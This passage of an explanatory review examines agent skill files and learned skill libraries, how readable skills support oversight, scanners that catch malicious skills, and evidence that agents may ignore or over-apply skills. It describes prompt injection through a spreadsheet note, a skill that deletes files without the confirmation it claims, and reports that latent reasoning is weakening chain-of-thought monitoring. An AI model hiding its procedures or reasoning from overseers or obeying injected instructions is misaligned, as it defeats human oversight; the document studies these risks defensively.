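A more direct test is to run the agent again with the revised skill. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this on a separate set of validation tasks and accepts a revision only if it scores strictly higher than the current skill. By default, each revision makes at most four edits, and the model that writes them is given a record of earlier edits that failed. The validation set for ALFWorld had 140 tasks, so this test takes far more computation than rescoring old records. On a further 134 tasks, the resulting skill raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 83.6 to 95.5 per cent. On the same tasks, a skill written by human experts lowered the success rate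 of a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, from 73.1 to 56.7 per cent.

### Pruning by score

A skill that passes the gate joins the library alongside the version it came from. The library has a fixed capacity, so Skill-Pro uses scores to determine which skills to remove. After each run, every skill the agent used receives a gain equal to the average advantage over the steps when it was active. A skill's score is its total gain divided by the number of times the agent used it. For example, gains of 0.06, −0.02 and 0.02 over three uses give a score of 0.02.

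When the library is too full, Skill-Pro removes skills with scores of zero or less, along with near-duplicates. If that isn't enough, it removes the lowest-scoring skills that remain. The running average rises as the agent improves, so a skill that once did better than average can later do worse. One skill, HypothesisElimination, was revised repeatedly in this way, with several versions in the library at once, before version 12 became stable.

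Pruning corrects some of the gate's mistakes because it depends on what happened when the agent used the skill. But pruning doesn't show that the skill caused the result. A skill that the agent uses mostly in easy situations will get a high score whether or not it helps. If a run has only one reward at the end, Skill-Pro spreads it evenly over the steps and every skill in that run receives the same gain, so a useless skill can survive for a while by appearing in successful runs.

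### What the experiments found

The developers used Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, to learn Mastermind skills and the larger Qwen3-32B for ALFWorld. They compared Skill-Pro with several other methods. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) stores workflows drawn from past runs, while G-Memory stores general insights and fragments of runs. ReAct stores no memory and alternates between reasoning and acting. The simplest agent chooses an action directly from the current state. The table gives success rates for ALFWorld and average rewards for Mastermind.

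| | ALFWorld, training tasks | ALFWorld, new tasks | Mastermind, standard | Mastermind, hard | Mastermind, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-Pro | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.606 | 0.463 | 0.333 |
| AWM | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.546 | 0.299 | 0.294 |
| G-Memory | 0.681 | 0.812 | 0.577 | 0.406 | 0.356 |
| ReAct | 0.580 | 0.640 | 0.557 | 0.405 | 0.263 |
| Simplest agent | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.388 | 0.336 | 0.272 |

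On ALFWorld's training tasks, Skill-Pro beat AWM, the best of the alternatives, by 20 percentage points. Skill-Pro did just as well on new tasks, which is good evidence that its skills transfer. But AWM came within 0.9 percentage points of Skill-Pro on the new tasks, and with about fifty runs per setting, that gap is less than one task. The published margins of error don't help in judging the gap, because they seem to measure different things. AWM's margin of 4.2 points matches the uncertainty in an average over fifty tasks, while Skill-Pro's margin of 28.7 points matches the spread of individual successes and failures.

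In standard Mastermind, Skill-Pro scored 0.606 and the agent without skills scored 0.388. Some of this gain comes from the prompt rather than from what the agent learned. Skill-Pro's prompt makes the model reason through each step of the skill before it acts, which the agent without skills doesn't do. ReAct, which reasons but has no memory, scored 0.557, more than three-quarters of the improvement. On the hardest level, G-Memory scored slightly higher than Skill-Pro.

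The developers also removed parts of Skill-Pro one at a time and tested the result on standard Mastermind:

| Version | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.606 |
| Neutral summaries of runs instead of corrections | 0.530 |
| Starting skills, never revised | 0.482 |
| No PPO Gate | 0.453 |
| Oldest skills removed instead of lowest-scoring | 0.439 |

Without the gate, or without pruning by score, the agent did worse than if it had never revised its starting skills. Individual games varied a lot, with standard deviations around 0.2, so the order of the lower rows is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that filtering matters at least as much as writing good corrections. The experiment removed the gate but didn't try other thresholds, so the results don't support the threshold of zero in particular.

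The test of neutral summaries is also less clear than it looks, since corrections may have done better partly because some summaries were wrong. According to the summary that the developers print of the Mastermind game above, the player guessed the code on the tenth turn, but the player never guessed it.

Other models could use the skills Gemma-2-9B had learned. With them, average Mastermind rewards rose from 0.497 to 0.615 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.613 to 0.647 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.414 to 0.444 for Gemma-3-4B. Rewards again varied widely between games, so only Qwen3-32B's gain is substantial. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a similar transfer from strong models to weak ones. A strong model attempts each task, and the system turns the runs that pass a check into text skills, with references to the recorded events behind each part. Weaker models pass more tasks with these skills than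 without them, and most of the gain is on tasks the strong model had solved.

None of the models in Skill-Pro's main tests was among the strongest available, and stronger models may have less to gain. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that skills helped weaker models more consistently. On one group of workplace tasks, skills raised the small Gemma 4 E4B's score by 14.2 percentage points but GPT-5.4's by only 3.1. However, Yang and colleagues' skills raised GPT-5.5's average over six benchmarks by 23.5 points, with the largest gains on spreadsheets and office documents, where the agent must follow strict procedures and formats.

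### How much does the agent reuse?

*ProcMEM* emphasises "superior reuse rates" as well as performance. The reuse rate is the share of stored items that the agent uses at least once during the evaluation. On Mastermind, Skill-Pro's reuse rate was 0.925, and the next best was 0.349, for a system that stores whole past runs and retrieves similar ones.

These rates depend heavily on the size of the library. Skill-Pro stored only eight skills (816 tokens, at about 102 per skill), and an agent has plenty of opportunities to try each of them once over fifty games. The system that stored whole runs had roughly 44 of them (116,527 tokens, at about 2,675 per run). Its rate of 0.349 means that it used about 15 runs, nearly twice as many items as Skill-Pro stored. A library with one skill that the agent used once would score 1, even if the skill did nothing useful.

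The evidence that Skill-Pro saves space is more convincing. AWM stored 391,706 tokens, 480 times as many as Skill-Pro, and did worse in most of the tests. Skill-Pro also added only 273 tokens to the prompt at each step, compared with 2,698 for the system that retrieved whole runs. These figures exclude the computation used for learning, which includes diagnosing the runs, writing candidate skills and scoring them.

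### Keeping the runs instead

Condensing a run into a hundred tokens loses most of what happened. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this matters by storing the original successful runs from training tasks, general scripts that a model wrote from those runs, or both. For a new task, it finds the most similar stored tasks by comparing embeddings and adds their memories to the prompt.

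GPT-4o succeeded on 42 per cent of ALFWorld's test tasks without memory, 56 per cent with scripts, 74 per cent with whole runs and 78 per cent with both. Using both also cut the average number of steps from 24 to 15. Whole runs beat scripts on the test tasks for all three models, even though Fang and colleagues write that scripts generalise better to different tasks. Memory didn't always help. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips, GPT-4o's score for meeting hard constraints fell from 12.9 to 9.8 with both kinds of memory.

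Memp can also update its memory while it works. Revising a memory after it had led to a failure worked better than adding every new run or adding only successful runs. Unlike Skill-Pro, Memp does not test these revisions first, and it needs the benchmark to report whether a task succeeded.

Retrieving whole runs worked much less well in Skill-Pro's comparison, where the system that did so solved only 40 per cent of ALFWorld's new tasks. One possible reason is that Memp stored reference solutions for its training tasks, while the other system stored an agent's own attempts, including its mistakes. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that memories of past workflows contain failed branches and irrelevant exploration, which can make an agent drift off task or run out of time. Skills helped most when they condensed such experience into a procedure.

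But condensing can also remove what the next task needs. In *SkillEvolBench*, Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents three related tasks to learn from, froze their skills and then set three harder tasks of the same kind. Skills that Claude Opus 4.6 derived from its own runs raised its success on the original tasks from 38.9 to 48.9 per cent but lowered it on the harder tasks from 37.8 to 32.2 per cent. Across ten model configurations, agents that could consult compacted records of their runs had the highest average success on the harder tasks, at 37.6 per cent. Lei and colleagues conclude that current agents are good at patching a procedure for familiar tasks but rarely turn it into a skill that works elsewhere. Skill-Pro had better results on new ALFWorld tasks, but ALFWorld's simulated household chores vary less than the office and programming work in SkillEvolBench.

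### The proposal to make skills implicit

Appendix F.1 of the Skill-Pro paper contrasts human procedural memory, which it describes as largely implicit and not directly observable, with Skill-Pro's skills, which are explicit and readable, as Claude's are. This makes the skills easier to learn, inspect and control. The developers add that explicit skills need not be visible to end users, since a system can use them as internal procedures and hide them while it runs, which is system-level concealment.

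The appendix then suggests changing the form of the skills. Skills that the agent uses often could gradually become more compact, as one of the following:

- Code modules. For Mastermind, this could be a program that compares each guess with a list of earlier ones.
- Parameterised procedures, which are fixed routines with values to fill in, such as the length of the code and the permitted digits.
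- Latent control policies, which would guide the agent's actions through learned numbers.

The agent could use any of these without going through natural language. The developers also suggest separating skill execution from language generation entirely. Mature skills would run directly, and the system would keep the readable versions for learning, evaluation and debugging. Readable skills would then be a stage on the way to something closer to human procedural memory. The idea resembles Anderson's account of practice.

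The paper proposes this as future work and doesn't test any of it. Every skill in its experiments is text that the model reads, although other groups have built and tested code compilers and latent skills.

Keeping a readable version for learning is difficult because Skill-Pro's learning method assumes that the text guides the agent. The PPO Gate measures how a change in wording alters the model's choices. If a program or a set of learned numbers made those choices instead, the gate would be scoring text that the agent no longer used. The appendix doesn't explain how to keep the text and its replacement consistent.

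## What does readability give an overseer?

Moving a frequently used skill out of text could save computation, but it would also remove some of the ways people check and correct an agent. A reviewer can read a written skill before the agent uses it, compare versions, trace a rule to the run that produced it, edit a single line, withdraw the skill, and test the agent with and without it.

### Six uses of the text

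Reading a skill before the agent uses it can prevent harm. At the firm with the monthly report, a reviewer would check the skill's steps against its description and look for anything the task doesn't need, such as an instruction to send the spreadsheet to an outside address. A language model can also do this review, and Cisco and NVIDIA both publish scanners that can use one.

The reviewer compares versions with software that marks the lines that differ. If somebody raises the threshold from 10 to 20 per cent for flagging a change in sales, the reviewer sees that line at once and can skip the rest. The reviewer can't do this with an adapter, because it has no lines of text to compare.

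Tracing a rule to its origin matters most when agents write their own skills. A skill's text doesn't show which runs produced a rule, so the harness has to record each run and which revisions it led to. A reviewer who finds an odd rule can then look up the runs behind it. *MemAudit* (2026) starts from a harmful action by an agent, looks for the stored memories that probably caused it, and removes them, though it may also remove useful memories by mistake.

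Editing one line is quick, but the change can have side effects because the model interprets all the instructions together. The firm would be wise to rerun a few old spreadsheets afterwards.

The operator can withdraw a skill by deleting its folder, which is much more reliable than asking the agent to forget something. *HEAMS* (2026) tested six agent memory systems. One, HippoRAG, deletes only items that match the request word for word, so it erased nothing when users asked in everyday language. Others that accept such requests often failed to carry them out.

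Readable text helps an overseer choose tasks for testing the agent with and without the skill. Someone who has read the rule about refunds knows to include a spreadsheet with refunds in it. The test itself doesn't require readable text, since the operator can also remove a skill stored in an adapter.

In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory in language models, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) also prefer external storage for oversight. They think that memory outside the model best supports recording where an item came from, who may use it and when it was deleted, and that memory inside the model is the weakest for auditing and deletion. This is a judgement about designs, and HEAMS shows that a system can store its memories outside the model and still fail to delete them.

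### The evidence behind a rule

A written procedure usually contains conclusions without the evidence for them. For example, SKILL.md includes an instruction to point out any change of more than 10 per cent. A reviewer can't tell from this line whether the firm settled on 10 per cent after years of experience or an agent chose it after one unusual month.

A rule can also lose the conditions under which it holds. In *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang had models repeatedly rewrite the lessons they had drawn from earlier tasks. One lesson, from a puzzle about recolouring the largest object, at first gave maximum size as an example of what to look for. After 50 rewrites, it referred only to the maximum of some "numeric attribute". Another lesson listed a lighter, a fire or an oven as things that may be needed to change the state of a substance, but many such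 tasks require cooling.

Agents performed worse with written lessons. Zhang took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 always solved without memory and had it write lessons from their correct solutions. With those lessons, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. Agents that kept selected original records and wrote no lessons did at least as well as agents using any method that rewrote the records.

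A reviewer would find nothing false in the lesson about numeric attributes, so reading alone might not reveal the problem. The operator can reduce this risk by storing the skill with the original runs, which use no tokens unless somebody loads them. The risk is lower when a person wrote the skill, because the reviewer can ask the author.

### Paired runs on public skills

Someone who installs a public skill often knows neither its author nor its history. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) describes SkillAudit, a system that tests such skills automatically. A language model reads SKILL.md and devises three tasks the skill should help with. An agent attempts each task once with the skill and once without it, in an isolated environment. Another model scores both results against the same checklist. If nine of ten items pass with the skill and seven without it,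 the gain is 0.2.

SkillAudit tested 226 highly ranked skills from 23 occupational categories. With GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness, the average pass rate was 94.6 per cent with the skills and 76.3 per cent without them. The gain ranged from 5.1 percentage points for building and grounds cleaning skills to 39.5 points for education skills. Across six combinations of model and harness, skills helped least where the agent already did well without them. The averages probably overstate the everyday benefit, because SkillAudit designs its tasks to test what the skill offers and the agent lacks.

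The skills raised average token use from about 40,000 to 43,000 per task and average time from 157 to 165 seconds. On the developers' measure, the average token "saving" was −23.8 per cent, which looks much worse. That measure averages the percentage change for each task, which exaggerates increases. If a skill raises one task from 20,000 tokens to 40,000 and cuts another from 40,000 to 20,000, total use is the same, but the savings are −100 and +50 per cent, an average of −25 per cent. The skills do seem to add more tokens than they save, but the overall increase is smaller than 23.8 per cent.

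To assess safety, SkillAudit first has a model scan each skill for 21 kinds of risk. It then sets up a situation in which an agent could trigger each risk the scan found. Of the 226 skills, the scan found no risks in 128, and SkillAudit rated 17 (7.5 per cent) as risky. This rating is lenient because a skill starts with 100 points, counts as risky only below 80, and loses at most 15 for one high-severity flaw, even if the agent triggers it in the test. A skill with a single serious flaw therefore receives only a caution.

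The same skill can also be safer with one agent than with another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Claude Code, triggered 23 per cent of the risks the scan found. In Codex, GPT-5.1 triggered 37 per cent and GPT-5.4 triggered 53 per cent. Claude refused more often. A reviewer who approves a skill for one agent therefore can't assume that the same text is safe with another. Each task ran only once in each condition, so the result for any single skill is uncertain.

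### Behaviour that the description leaves out

Some skills do things that their descriptions don't mention. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of public registries that found plainly malicious skills as well as useful-looking ones with undisclosed capabilities. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), current marketplace scanners can't verify that a skill's documentation matches its behavior.

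Code that looks suspicious may be harmless, since a program that formats documents has to open files. SkillSentry, which Li and colleagues built, therefore works out what the advertised task requires and reads the whole package for anything that might go further. It tests each suspicion by running the same task four times, with and without the skill in both an ordinary environment and one with an added decoy, such as a fake password that the task doesn't need. If an action occurs only with the skill, the skill probably caused it. SkillSentry reports a violation only if the action succeeded and the task didn't call for it.

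According to its documentation, one skill would ask for confirmation before deleting temporary files. Skill Vetter, a scanner that uses a language model to read the package, accepted this claim. But the skill deleted the files without asking when SkillSentry ran it.

The table compares the two scanners on three test sets. POISE contains harmful skills that attackers have disguised without removing the harmful part.

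| | Skill Vetter: harmful skills caught | Skill Vetter: clean skills flagged | SkillSentry: harmful skills caught | SkillSentry: clean skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillTrustBench | 97.5% | 49.5% | 96.1% | 4.2% |
| MalSkillBench | 98.7% | 3.9% | 94.7% | 2.3% |
| POISE | 2.8% | 14.3% | 98.4% | 6.7% |

Reading skills to find harmful ones worked well on MalSkillBench, but it flagged half of the clean skills on SkillTrustBench and missed nearly all the harmful ones on POISE. Cisco's scanner, which used a different model-based review, did better on POISE, catching 70 per cent of the harmful skills.

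Running skills without reading them first was worse still. The full version of SkillSentry caught 96 per cent of the harmful skills on SkillTrustBench. When Li and colleagues removed the reading stage, it caught only 8 per cent, because the test tasks rarely created the conditions that set off the hidden behaviour. Reading without running caught 80 per cent. The combination works because the system can use the text to decide what to test. Most of the percentages for the reduced versions are multiples of 4, which suggests groups of only about 25 skills, but a fall from 96 to 8 per cent is too large to be chance.

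It also takes a lot of time and tokens. On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry took two minutes and about 188,000 input tokens per skill, while Skill Vetter took 22 seconds and about 3,100.

### Can users judge a skill from its file?

Most people who install a skill won't run controlled tests. They rely on SKILL.md, which serves both as instructions for the agent and as a description for people. Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, examined whether 878 cybersecurity skill files from five public collections contained the information a user needs. A program searched each file for headings and phrases that indicate four kinds of content:

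| Content | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Inputs, tools or evidence that the skill relies on | 92.1% |
| The result it produces | 63.0% |
| Its limits | 51.4% |
| An example | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

Only 20 files had all four. If each kind of content had appeared independently of the others, about 50 would have.

Wen also tried to devise a simple first test for each of six skills that look for suspicious network traffic. One skill's file included a sample result, which was enough to set up the test. For the other five, Wen had to look in the accompanying code for details such as the command to run or the output format.

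The study measured wording and did not test users. Its program counted a heading such as "Usage" as an example even if the text under it explained little, and nobody checked the results against human judgement, so the percentages are rough. They still suggest that instructions can be detailed enough for an agent but leave a buyer unsure what to expect.

### How much oversight depends on text?

Skill files are one of several kinds of text that overseers rely on. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined this dependence in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They interviewed 25 experts, reviewed the literature and identified more than twenty ways oversight could weaken.

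Several current oversight methods need readable text. Monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Overseers can also read an agent's stored memories and the messages that agents send each other. The methods that don't need such text have weaknesses. In a summary of the report, Taylor calls monitoring actions alone a floor for oversight, but not sufficient. Methods that examine a model's internal numbers are promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

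Taylor writes that today's systems store memories in text, which supports oversight, but that future systems might store them as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. Soft tokens and adapters would similarly store skills as vectors or weights instead of text. Taylor's report advises developers to preserve text-based memory and reasoning where possible, and to keep logs detailed enough for investigators to reproduce worrying behaviour.

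Experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. In latent reasoning, a model works through a problem in its internal numbers without writing out the steps. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, one of the strongest current sources of oversight would disappear if latent reasoning became standard. Latent reasoning and latent skills are distinct. An agent could follow a readable skill without writing down its reasoning, or use a latent skill such as an adapter and explain each step in words. If both the skill and the reasoning were latent, an overseer would have to rely mostly on the agent's actions and on immature methods for examining its internal numbers.

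UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December 2026 that, in pre-release tests, several properties that oversight depends on were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some changes to a model's architecture also improve its ability to reason without writing. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written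 reasoning.

The May report's warning about memory is a forecast that draws heavily on expert opinion, whereas the December result is a measurement. That result concerns reasoning within a task, so it doesn't show that developers are abandoning text for storing skills. It still matters for readable skills, because a model that can do more without writing anything down can also depart from a written procedure without leaving any sign in its reasoning. The skill file would still show what the operator asked for, but it would become harder to tell whether the agent did it.

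The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers count the harm to monitoring as a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning until other methods give similar insight. The same argument applies to latent skills, though an operator who keeps the source skill loses less insight.

### What readable text costs

The most obvious drawback of a readable skill is the number of tokens it uses. A harness normally sends the whole context to the model at every call. If SKILL.md has 5,000 tokens and the agent makes twenty more calls after loading it, the model receives 100,000 tokens of the same instructions. Providers can store the results of processing repeated text, which lowers the price, but the text still fills part of the context window. The firm would hardly notice the added cost for one report a month. A company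 that runs the same skill thousands of times a day might save a lot by moving it into code or numbers.

The model also interprets the text anew each time, so the same instructions can lead to different behavior, as they did with SkillAudit's three agents. Whether agents reliably follow the text at all needs separate testing.

Readable skills can also expose a firm's proprietary methods, because anyone who obtains the skill files can use the procedures immediately. Restricting access to the files protects the methods but also prevents outside reviewers from reading them.

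Finally, the harness joins the operator's instructions, the skill and the user's documents into one sequence of tokens, and nothing forces the model to treat a document only as information. If October's spreadsheet contained a note telling the reader to include refunds, the model might follow the note instead of SKILL.md. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. A malicious skill is more persistent than a malicious document because the harness can load it again for many later tasks.

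Compiling the calculation into code would prevent such a note from changing the totals, because the program would treat the note as data. Moving the skill into an adapter would help less. It would remove the instructions from the prompt, where other text can contradict or imitate them, but the model would still read the note in the spreadsheet.

### Readable in principle, but never read

All six uses depend on someone having time for them. *Context Matters* (2026) counted 86,800 skills on one marketplace, Skills.sh, in March 2026. At ten minutes per skill, a reviewer working 1,800 hours a year would need eight years to read them all once. Finding the right skill to read is also hard. *Skill-Composer* (2026) entered a full task description into a marketplace's search box, and the search returned nothing. An agent that did the searching instead recommended 11 different skills over three attempts,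 many of them overlapping.

Machines can read more skills than people can, but a skill they flag isn't necessarily malicious. *Context Matters* found that marketplaces' own scanners flagged between 6 and 46.8 per cent of skills as suspicious, depending on the marketplace. The high rates could mean many malicious skills or many false alarms. Cost limits how much machines can read, too. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) scanned only 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, partly because scanning every listing would have cost too much.

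The problem is smaller for an operator's own library. The firm could read fifty installed skills in about a day and then check only the changes. Anyone could read Skill-Pro's eight Mastermind skills in a few minutes. But an agent that keeps revising its skills can produce changes faster than a person can assess them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same complaint about the intermediate steps that agents already ask users to check.

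The readability of a skill library prevents no failures until someone reads it, and a formal approval step doesn't ensure that anyone does. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for reviews in which people lack the time, evidence or authority to judge independently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless.

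Readability can still help after something goes wrong. An investigator who knows which skill the agent loaded has to read only one file, not 86,800, and can test the agent again with the suspect line removed. This requires the operator to have kept the exact version the agent used. If the agent has since rewritten the skill and the harness saved no copy, the investigator will read a different procedure from the one the agent loaded.

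## Do agents act on the skills they are given?

Reading SKILL.md helps an overseer predict an agent's behavior only if the text affects what the agent does. Asking the agent whether it followed the file is not a reliable way to find out, because people often misreport the causes of their choices and agents may too.

The firm has to change the skill and compare the results. Removing the file tests whether the agent needs it. Replacing it with unrelated text of the same length tests whether the content matters or only the extra text. Changing one line tests whether the agent follows that line, which the paired audits of whole skills can't establish.

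Changing a line in a skill file can reveal more than deleting it. If the firm deletes the rule that excludes refunds and the totals stay the same, the agent may have ignored the rule, or it may have followed it before and now exclude refunds because of its training. If the firm changes the rule to include refunds, an agent that follows the file will produce different totals for any month with refunds.

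### Changing what an agent remembers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, made such changes to the memories of agents that learn from experience. Some memories were raw records of earlier successful runs, with every observation and action. Others were condensed lessons that a model had drawn from past runs, such as advice to look up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous.

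The researchers removed each kind of memory, or kept its heading in the prompt with nothing underneath. They also shuffled the steps of past runs, or replaced the runs with ones from unrelated tasks. They garbled key words in the lessons, or replaced the text with symbols such as "$$$ ###" or remarks such as "Literature contains various genres and styles."

The tests covered four memory systems and 13 models in nine environments, including factual questions, mathematics, websites and ALFWorld's household tasks. The table gives results for Qwen3-235B on 134 ALFWorld tasks using G-Memory, a system in which several agents share a memory.

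| Change to the memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6% |
| Content of the agents' own past runs removed | 71.6% |
| Reference runs replaced with unrelated ones | 47.8% |

Agents solved one fewer of the 134 tasks when their lessons were replaced with symbols. They solved 41 fewer when their reference runs were replaced with unrelated ones, though part of that drop may have come from the unrelated runs misleading them. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the agents' own past runs lowered success from 75.4 to 47.0 per cent, while changing the lessons had small and inconsistent effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a system called ExpeL, scored 53 per cent on a hundred factual questions with its lessons intact and between 47 and 56 per cent when they were changed.

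Past runs might have masked the lessons' effect, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on all four groups of website tasks. Replacing them with symbols or irrelevant remarks had little effect on success and sometimes raised it slightly. This suggests that the benefit came from something other than the lessons' meaning, or that the drop after removal was partly chance.

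Agents didn't always depend on past runs either. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62 per cent with its memory intact and 63 to 65 per cent with every altered version of either kind of memory. The model probably knew enough to answer without its memory.

These experiments show that success depended much less on lessons than on past runs. Agents may still have acted on the lessons, because a lesson can change what an agent does without changing whether it succeeds, and gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which lessons did change what an agent did. A user asked for Anker chargers and their prices. With lessons in its prompt, the agent typed the search term, saw unrelated products and followed a lesson about failed searches by telling the user that there were no Anker chargers. Without the lessons, it pressed Enter after typing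 and found chargers from $8.99 to $59.99.

The garbled lessons were also a weak test. In the published example, the garbled version still advises looking up the exact name, so an agent could follow it almost as well as the original. The symbols and irrelevant remarks are better evidence.

### Are lessons like skill files?

A ReasoningBank lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and one to five sentences of advice. The system inserts the lesson automatically when a task resembles an earlier one. A skill file is usually much longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillsBench* that the median public SKILL.md has about 1,200 tokens. A skill file may contain exact commands, file formats and scripts, and the model normally decides whether to open it.

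These differences give an agent more to act on. Zhao and colleagues name vagueness as one reason lessons have little effect, and a specific procedure should have less of this problem. They did not test SKILL.md files, so their results apply most directly to short lessons and perhaps to Skill-Pro's skills of about 100 tokens. Skill-Pro's gate can partly check whether an edit to a skill affects behavior, because if every probability ratio is close to 1, the edit had little influence on the recorded actions.

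The three newest models in the study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all showed the same pattern. Later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 might behave differently.

### What do skill files contribute?

*Demystifying Agent Skills* examines full skill files and concludes that they work mainly by "procedural anchoring", or keeping the agent to a reliable sequence of steps and checks. Such anchoring accounted for 65.7 per cent of skill cases, while supplying knowledge the agent lacked accounted for only 4.5 per cent.

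These shares came from 528 comparisons. In each, a language model judge read excerpts from three attempts at the same task: one without memory, one with a cleaned-up record of past runs, and one with a skill written from those runs. The judge also saw the task, the results and the skill, then chose one of five labels for the skill's effect: gave a usable procedure, supplied knowledge, warned of a pitfall, had no meaningful use, or misled the agent.

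The percentages therefore describe the judge's labels and don't measure shares of any improvement. Agents succeeded in 327 of the 528 runs with a skill and in 312 without any memory, a difference small enough to be chance. The judge credited procedural anchoring in about 347 runs. Most of those runs can't be additional successes caused by skills unless skills also caused nearly as many failures.

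The judge also seems to have overstated how much skills helped. It classed 326 skill runs as successful and attributed 325 of them to the skill's guidance, although agents without memory succeeded almost as often. It even classed 10.4 per cent of the runs without memory as skill-guided successes. A person checked the categories the judge used, but not the full set of comparisons.

Better evidence comes from varying the skill's content. On 26 command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 50.0 per cent of attempts without any memory. Its success rate was 79.2 per cent with a skill written from five successful runs, but 47.7 per cent with one written from five failed runs. A short plan based only on the task's instructions also gave 47.7 per cent, so procedural text alone was not enough, and the agents must have been responding to the skills' content. However, the skills came from earlier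 attempts at the same tasks, so details of those tasks may explain some of the gain.

A record of which files an agent opened is weak evidence of what guided it. When *Demystifying Agent Skills* increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, the average share of opened or used skills that were meant for the task fell from 29.6 to 3.3 per cent, but the success rate rose slightly, from 36.4 to 39.3 per cent. Agents evidently opened many skills they didn't need, or got some help from related ones.

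Estimates of how often agents follow skills vary widely. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, the judge found that agents misapplied or ignored the skill in 10.0 per cent of skill runs. In *Skill Following* (2026), human annotators found that agents followed a retrieved skill appropriately in only 9.3 per cent of their sample. That study's coding tests use short programming exercises, which models can often solve without help.

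### Following a skill where it doesn't apply

Suppose an employee at the firm asks which products customers returned most often in October. The request comes with a sales spreadsheet, so the agent loads the monthly-report skill, removes the refunds as instructed and reports that there were no returns. The answer is wrong even though the skill file is correct and the agent followed it.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, measured this kind of error in tasks where the agent has to choose a tool. They collected cases in which a stored skill looked relevant but called for the wrong tool. Just before the model named a tool, they calculated

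margin = highest score of a wrong tool − highest score of the right tool or of calling none

The scores are logits, the numbers a model converts into probabilities. Each extra point of margin multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong tool by about 2.7.

Without skills, the model's margin in favor of the wrong tool was 7.31, or odds of about 1,500 to 1. With two retrieved skills that contained only procedures, the margin rose to 10.71, or about 45,000 to 1. The skills therefore strengthened a strong existing preference for the wrong tool and multiplied the odds by about thirty.

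Lin and colleagues then added notes to each skill on when it applies, what warning signs to look for, what to avoid and how to recover from mistakes. The margin fell to 2.26, which still favours the wrong tool by about ten to one. Adding other text of the same length instead reduced the margin to between 5.14 and 6.60, so length alone could account for about half to two-thirds of the improvement.

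To test the notes themselves, the researchers blocked the model's attention to them when it chose a tool. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Blocking it raised the margin by 3.45 on the smaller Qwen3-8B, but on Qwen3-14B it raised the preference for the wrong tool by only 0.27.

The table shows accuracy on BFCL, a test of 800 tool-using conversations, some of which tempt the agent to call an unsuitable tool.

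| Model | No skills | Procedures only | With notes on limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.13% | 33.88% | 38.88% |
| Qwen3-14B | 39.88% | 37.38% | 42.50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.50% | 46.75% | 46.88% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.00% | 53.38% | 53.75% |

Skills that contained only procedures slightly harmed the two smaller models and helped the two larger ones. The notes clearly helped the smaller models, but for Qwen3-32B they made a difference of one conversation. They helped Qwen3-32B more on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where they raised its success rate from 66.07 to 76.19 per cent. The AppWorld system could also use the notes to repair mistakes during a task.

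Over-imitation is also a security problem. In a prompt injection test on the two smaller models, attacks succeeded more often with procedure-only skills than with no skills, and least often with skills that included notes. Lin and colleagues tested only Qwen models and turned off their extended reasoning. A model that reasons before it acts might notice more often that a skill doesn't fit.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, had agents based on newer models write programs for simulated robot arms, using a library of general and expert skills. They traced each line of an agent's first program to its source. New code made up 24 per cent of the lines for Claude Opus 5 at a high reasoning setting, 18 per cent for Opus 5.5, and only 4 to 7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models.

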